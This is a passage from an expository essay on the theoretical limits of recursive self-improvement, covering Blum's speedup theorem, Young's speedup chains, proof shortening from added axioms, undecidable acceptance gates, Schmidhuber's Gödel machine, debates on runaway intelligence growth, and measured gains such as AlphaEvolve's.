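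Young proved that we can find such chains, together with the proofs, for every computable function. To see why, take any program p for the function, and choose a waiting time h that grows fast enough that h(m) is at least r(h(m − 1)) and at least as long as p takes on any input up to 2m. Let program u run p on input n and then wait until h(n − u) steps have passed. Each program is an r-speedup of the one before, because the wait determines program u's running time on every input from 2u onwards. The programs are easy to prove equivalent because they all output p's answer.

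Even an endless series of large, fully proved speedups therefore doesn't show that a function is speedable or that the latest program is any good. Comparing the latest program with the best known one is more informative than comparing it with the system's own earlier versions.

### Why provable speedups stop

The outcome is different if we start from a program that doesn't waste time in this way. Young proved that for the standard speedable functions, every chain of provably equivalent speedups from a good enough starting program is finite. Given the starting program, we can compute an upper bound on the chain's length.

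The memory version of Blum's function with r(t) = t² shows how such a limit arises. Suppose the starting program p uses at most h(n) cells on almost all inputs, where h is now the function from Blum's construction.

1. Each speedup reduces the number in the brackets by at least 1. After one speedup the program uses at most h(n − 1) cells, and after m speedups at most h(n − m).
2. The programs provably equivalent to p form a computable list, so we can combine them into a program D. This program also computes f. If its number is d, it uses at least h(n − d) cells on almost all inputs.
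3. D uses at most a constant factor more memory than each program on the list. Since h(n − d) is greater than the square of h(n − d − 1), every program on the list uses at least h(n − d − 1) cells on almost all inputs.

It follows that m is at most d + 1. If D's text has 10,000 bits, d can be about 10³⁰¹⁰, so this limit would not interrupt any chain that people could follow in practice. If we start from D itself, however, there is no provably equivalent speedup by squaring, even though f has infinitely many faster programs.

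### Adding axioms

A stronger formal system can prove more programs correct. It can also shorten proofs that were already possible. According to van Emde Boas, Kurt Gödel observed this in 1936 for systems that allow statements about more and more complicated objects, such as numbers, then sets of numbers, then sets of those sets.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later showed how much a single new axiom can shorten proofs. Let T be a theory and let a be a sentence, and suppose that no program can decide which sentences follow from T plus "not a". Then, for any computable function R, some theorem of T has a proof of m symbols when a is added as an axiom, but no proof of R(m) symbols or fewer in T alone.

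To prove this, consider the sentences "a or s", where s can be any sentence. With a as an axiom, each has a proof of a few lines. T alone proves "a or s" exactly when T plus "not a" proves s. Let m be the number of symbols in the short proof, and suppose that whenever T proves "a or s", its shortest proof in T has at most R(m) symbols. We could then decide whether T plus "not a" proves s by writing out the short proof of "a or s", counting its symbols and checking every proof in T of up to R(m) symbols. But we assumed that no program can decide this. With R(m) = 2ᵐ, a proof of 100 symbols in the stronger theory could replace one of more than 10³⁰ symbols in T.

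Van Emde Boas considers this a much simpler phenomenon than Blum speedup. The stronger theory proves additional sentences, so the two theories don't correspond to two programs for the same function. The argument also gives shorter proofs for infinitely many theorems, but not necessarily for almost all of them.

Shorter proofs can still help a self-improver a great deal, because the time an exhaustive search needs to find a proof grows exponentially with the proof's length. But they don't remove the floor. Suppose the self-improver starts with ZF, adds the axiom that ZF is consistent, then adds the axiom that the resulting system is consistent, and so on. If a program generates these axioms, that program and the self-improver together form a single program that prints one list of programs. As long as the programs on that list are correct, we can again combine them into a fixed program D. To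 get past this floor, the self-improver would need axioms that no program could have generated, so it would depend on whoever supplied them.

### Information from outside

For Blum's function, the missing information is which programs the construction ever cancels. A device that could answer every halting question would supply this information, and a self-improver with such a device could print an r-speedup of any ordinary program for f.

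A finite amount of information isn't enough. Lu points out that we can copy any finite result of training into a program's text, so that result can't by itself make a new class of problems solvable. The same reasoning applies to speed, because after a million answers from the device the self-improver is still a program with its own floor. An endless supply of answers doesn't help either if some program could have computed them.

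The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) similarly treats "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" as different claims, and argues that internal revision supports only the first. It also describes a result by Hector Zenil, according to which language models that train on their own output can't improve without limit unless they keep receiving information from outside or gain a way to build symbolic models.

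### New hardware and new tasks

Faster hardware shortens the running time of every program, including D, so it doesn't change which programs are faster. It may still be the best investment for a particular system. But for Blum's function even very large investments achieve little, because the minimum memory a program needs roughly squares from one input to the next. For program i, in the variant of the construction that cancels programs together, this minimum rises about 458,000-fold between inputs i + 6 and i + 7.

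Physics also limits how much any machine can compute, as Yampolskiy (2015) points out in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. He doesn't count buying more memory of the same type as recursive improvement, because it doesn't make the system better at improving itself, but he would count inventing a faster type of memory.

Changing the task is often more productive. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists several ways, such as accepting approximate answers, allowing a small chance of error, or aiming for good average performance instead of a good worst case. For the travelling salesman problem, people have found the shortest route for as many as 85,900 cities. For 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route within 0.0474 percent of the shortest.

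For Blum's function, accepting finitely many wrong answers is enough of a change, because a program can find pseudo-speedups mechanically.

Once the task can change, however, we need another way to decide whether a new version is better. Yampolskiy gives the example of two programs, one better at chess and the other at poker. Neither is an overall improvement on the other, and the theorems about programs that compute a single function don't determine which to prefer.

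### Deciding whether to accept a new version

The model assumes that every program on the list is correct, but a real self-improver has to check this somehow. It might compare the new version with the old one on a set of test inputs. Even a large set of tests can miss a difference, and so can a varied one. Consider two rules for binary numbers:

- Answer yes if the last two digits are different.
- Answer yes if the third digit from the right is 1.

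Both rules give no for 3 (011 in binary) and yes for 5 (101) and 6 (110), but they give different answers for 1 (001). This pair comes from an example of Lu's in which a learner asks a teacher questions to identify a rule.

Given any two programs that halt on every input, we would like to find a finite set of tests such that if the programs agree on those tests, they agree on every input. Lu proves that no program can find such a set for every pair. For example, let one program always output 0, and let the other output 1 on input n if a Turing machine Z halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise. If we had such a set for this pair, we could run the tests and learn whether Z ever halts.

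Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a related limit for automatic gates that accept or reject new versions of a program. They give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. No gate can always reach a decision and accept exactly those new versions that score higher than the old one. Suppose such a gate existed and the old version scored 0. A new version could run the gate on its own text, then output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate would therefore either accept a program that is no better or reject an improvement.

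The argument also works for other scores that depend only on the function a program computes, such as correctness, but it doesn't apply directly to speed. Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help, because if it made the wrong decision with probability at most 1/3, we could simulate every possible sequence of tosses and take the more likely decision to get an exact gate.

A gate that requires proofs, as Young's and Hutter's algorithms do, avoids accepting wrong programs but rejects some correct ones. Another option is to limit the number of candidates and the time spent testing each one. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can then find an improvement in the limited test whenever one exists. But they also construct a chain in which every new version does better in the limited test and worse on the true score.

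### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that looks for improvements. It starts by running an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher at the same time. The proof searcher uses a form of universal search to try out programs that write proofs. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, what we know about the environment, and a utility function, which measures the machine's expected reward. If the task were to settle Goldbach's conjecture, for example, the reward might be 1/t, where t is the time the machine takes.

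The machine rewrites itself only after it proves that switching to a particular new program now has higher utility than continuing to search. It doesn't have to calculate either utility. If a rewrite would double the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes very little time to install, it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile.

Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that making it has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another one. The proof is short because the value of waiting already includes the value of any better rewrite the machine would find later. If waiting were the better choice, the machine would have proved a false statement when it proved that switching is better. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true, since a consistent system can contain a false axiom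 about the environment.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Schmidhuber acknowledges that for some tasks and axioms, no rewrite can be proved useful. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine ends up with the best possible program, because a rewrite only has to be better than continuing with the current proof searcher.

Universal search and Hutter's algorithm never change the way they search, and Schmidhuber puts their constants at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine might reduce those constants because it can replace its own search method if it finds a proof that this is worthwhile, and its utility function can count every step. However, it has to find the first such proof with its initial method.

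Schmidhuber argues that Blum's theorem causes no problems for the machine, because the machine ignores any improvement that it can't prove useful. This is a fair defence of the optimality theorem, but it doesn't exempt the machine from Blum's theorem. If we give the machine an input n and nothing else, everything it does, including every rewrite, is a computation by its initial software. If it computes Blum's f correctly for every n, its initial software is a program for f, so some other program is far faster on almost all inputs.

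Yampolskiy mentions another obstacle, Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. If a program's new version will keep rewriting itself based on its own proofs, the old version may be unable to prove that switching to it is a good idea.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) constructs an endless sequence of self-improving programs and conjectures that a system can sustain such a process only if its first program has a certain ability to inspect itself. To show that the sequence is globally optimal, the paper matches the parts of its model to those of the Gödel machine, so the conditions of Schmidhuber's optimality theorem apply there too. The first program determines the rest of the sequence. If all the programs compute one fixed function, there is therefore a limit to how far the sequence can reduce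 running time.

### Arguments about runaway self-improvement

Many people have argued about whether an AI system could improve itself faster and faster until it far exceeds human abilities. Both sides could cite Blum's theorem. Those who think it could happen might say that for some functions, every program can be replaced by a faster one, so there is always room for improvement. Sceptics could point out that this is only known for functions constructed for the purpose, that a self-improver can't find most of the faster programs, and that many ordinary tasks have near-optimal programs.

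A system can improve a great deal without a procedure that turns every program for a speedable function into a much faster one, so the fact that no such procedure exists doesn't rule out runaway improvement. The system may need only a few large speedups on tasks that matter, and Blum's theorem doesn't exclude them.

Apart from Schmidhuber's answer, the published arguments here mostly rely on results other than Blum's theorem. Yampolskiy's discussion of limits, for example, covers Rice's theorem, Löb's theorem and the laws of physics, but not Blum's theorem. One of his arguments is similar to the argument for the floor. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of what the original program did, so the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption. Yampolskiy concludes that a self-rewriting program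 can't make itself more capable.

In this argument, everything a program will ever become counts as something it can already do. In that sense, D is already as fast as anything on the list, up to constant factors. But the constants can be enormous, and someone waiting for the answer will care whether the improvement has already happened. The argument therefore doesn't rule out improvements that matter in practice.

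Yampolskiy also reports a result by Matt Mahoney on how much information a self-improving program can gain. If nothing comes in from outside, we can describe the nth version by giving the first version and the number n. Describing the millionth version therefore takes only about 20 bits more than describing the first, plus a fixed amount of text. Yampolskiy concludes from this that such a system can gain very little knowledge. This doesn't limit how much speed it can gain, because a fast program can be as short as a slow one. Merge sort alone, for example, is shorter than the sorting programs that wait.

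Ramez Naam has argued that self-improvement won't take off if designing a mind gets harder with the square of its intelligence. A system twice as intelligent as its designers could then design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as they are, which is about 70 percent of its own level. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that the system could do better by copying itself, and that Naam's model assumes a fixed amount of computing power. It also argues that improvement could stop at a physical limit and still leave the system far above human abilities.

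This last reply is the most relevant to Blum's theorem. The theorem is about what happens as inputs grow without limit, but most people who worry about runaway improvement are asking what a system might do within a few years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) studies that question by modelling how fast capabilities grow and how long each round of improvement takes. If every round doubles a system's speed and takes a year, the system is 1,024 times as fast after ten years. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. The paper finds that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the length of a round rapidly approaches zero. Blum's theorem can't be used to predict whether that will happen, because it doesn't cover how long it takes to find a faster program.

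### Measured speedups

One measured case is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025. In this system, Gemini language models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests determine which changes to keep. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's identity needs when applied twice. This reduces the exponent in the running time from 2.807 to 2.792. For matrices with a million rows, it would save less than a fifth of the multiplications, ignoring overhead.

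AlphaEvolve also made a component of the software for training Gemini 23 percent faster, which reduced the total training time by 1 percent. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, this is a small example of an AI system helping to speed up the development of its successors. We can't tell from one gain whether later gains will be larger or smaller. Yampolskiy describes what might happen when someone runs a program optimizer on its own code. It might become 20 percent faster the first time and 3 percent faster the second, and after a few more rounds it would stop improving.

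Lu measured a different kind of self-revision, in which a program learns a rule from a teacher and can revise how it chooses questions. Partway through, Lu changed which inputs were common. After the change, in the larger of two settings, the self-revising program could guarantee the right answer for an average of 50 percent of inputs during learning, compared with 9 percent for a program that kept its old method. But a simple method that always chose the most useful question for the current sample did better than both and needed less computation than the self-revising program.

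None of these measurements can confirm or contradict Blum's theorem, because it has a proof and doesn't say that any of these tasks is speedable. Measurements also can't show that a task is speedable, because they cover only finitely many inputs, and a function's values on those don't affect whether it is speedable.

We can learn more from proofs that cover all input sizes. For example, in 2026 researchers found a linear-time spanning tree algorithm with the help of AI. Linear time is the lower bound for this problem, so later programs can be faster only by a constant factor.
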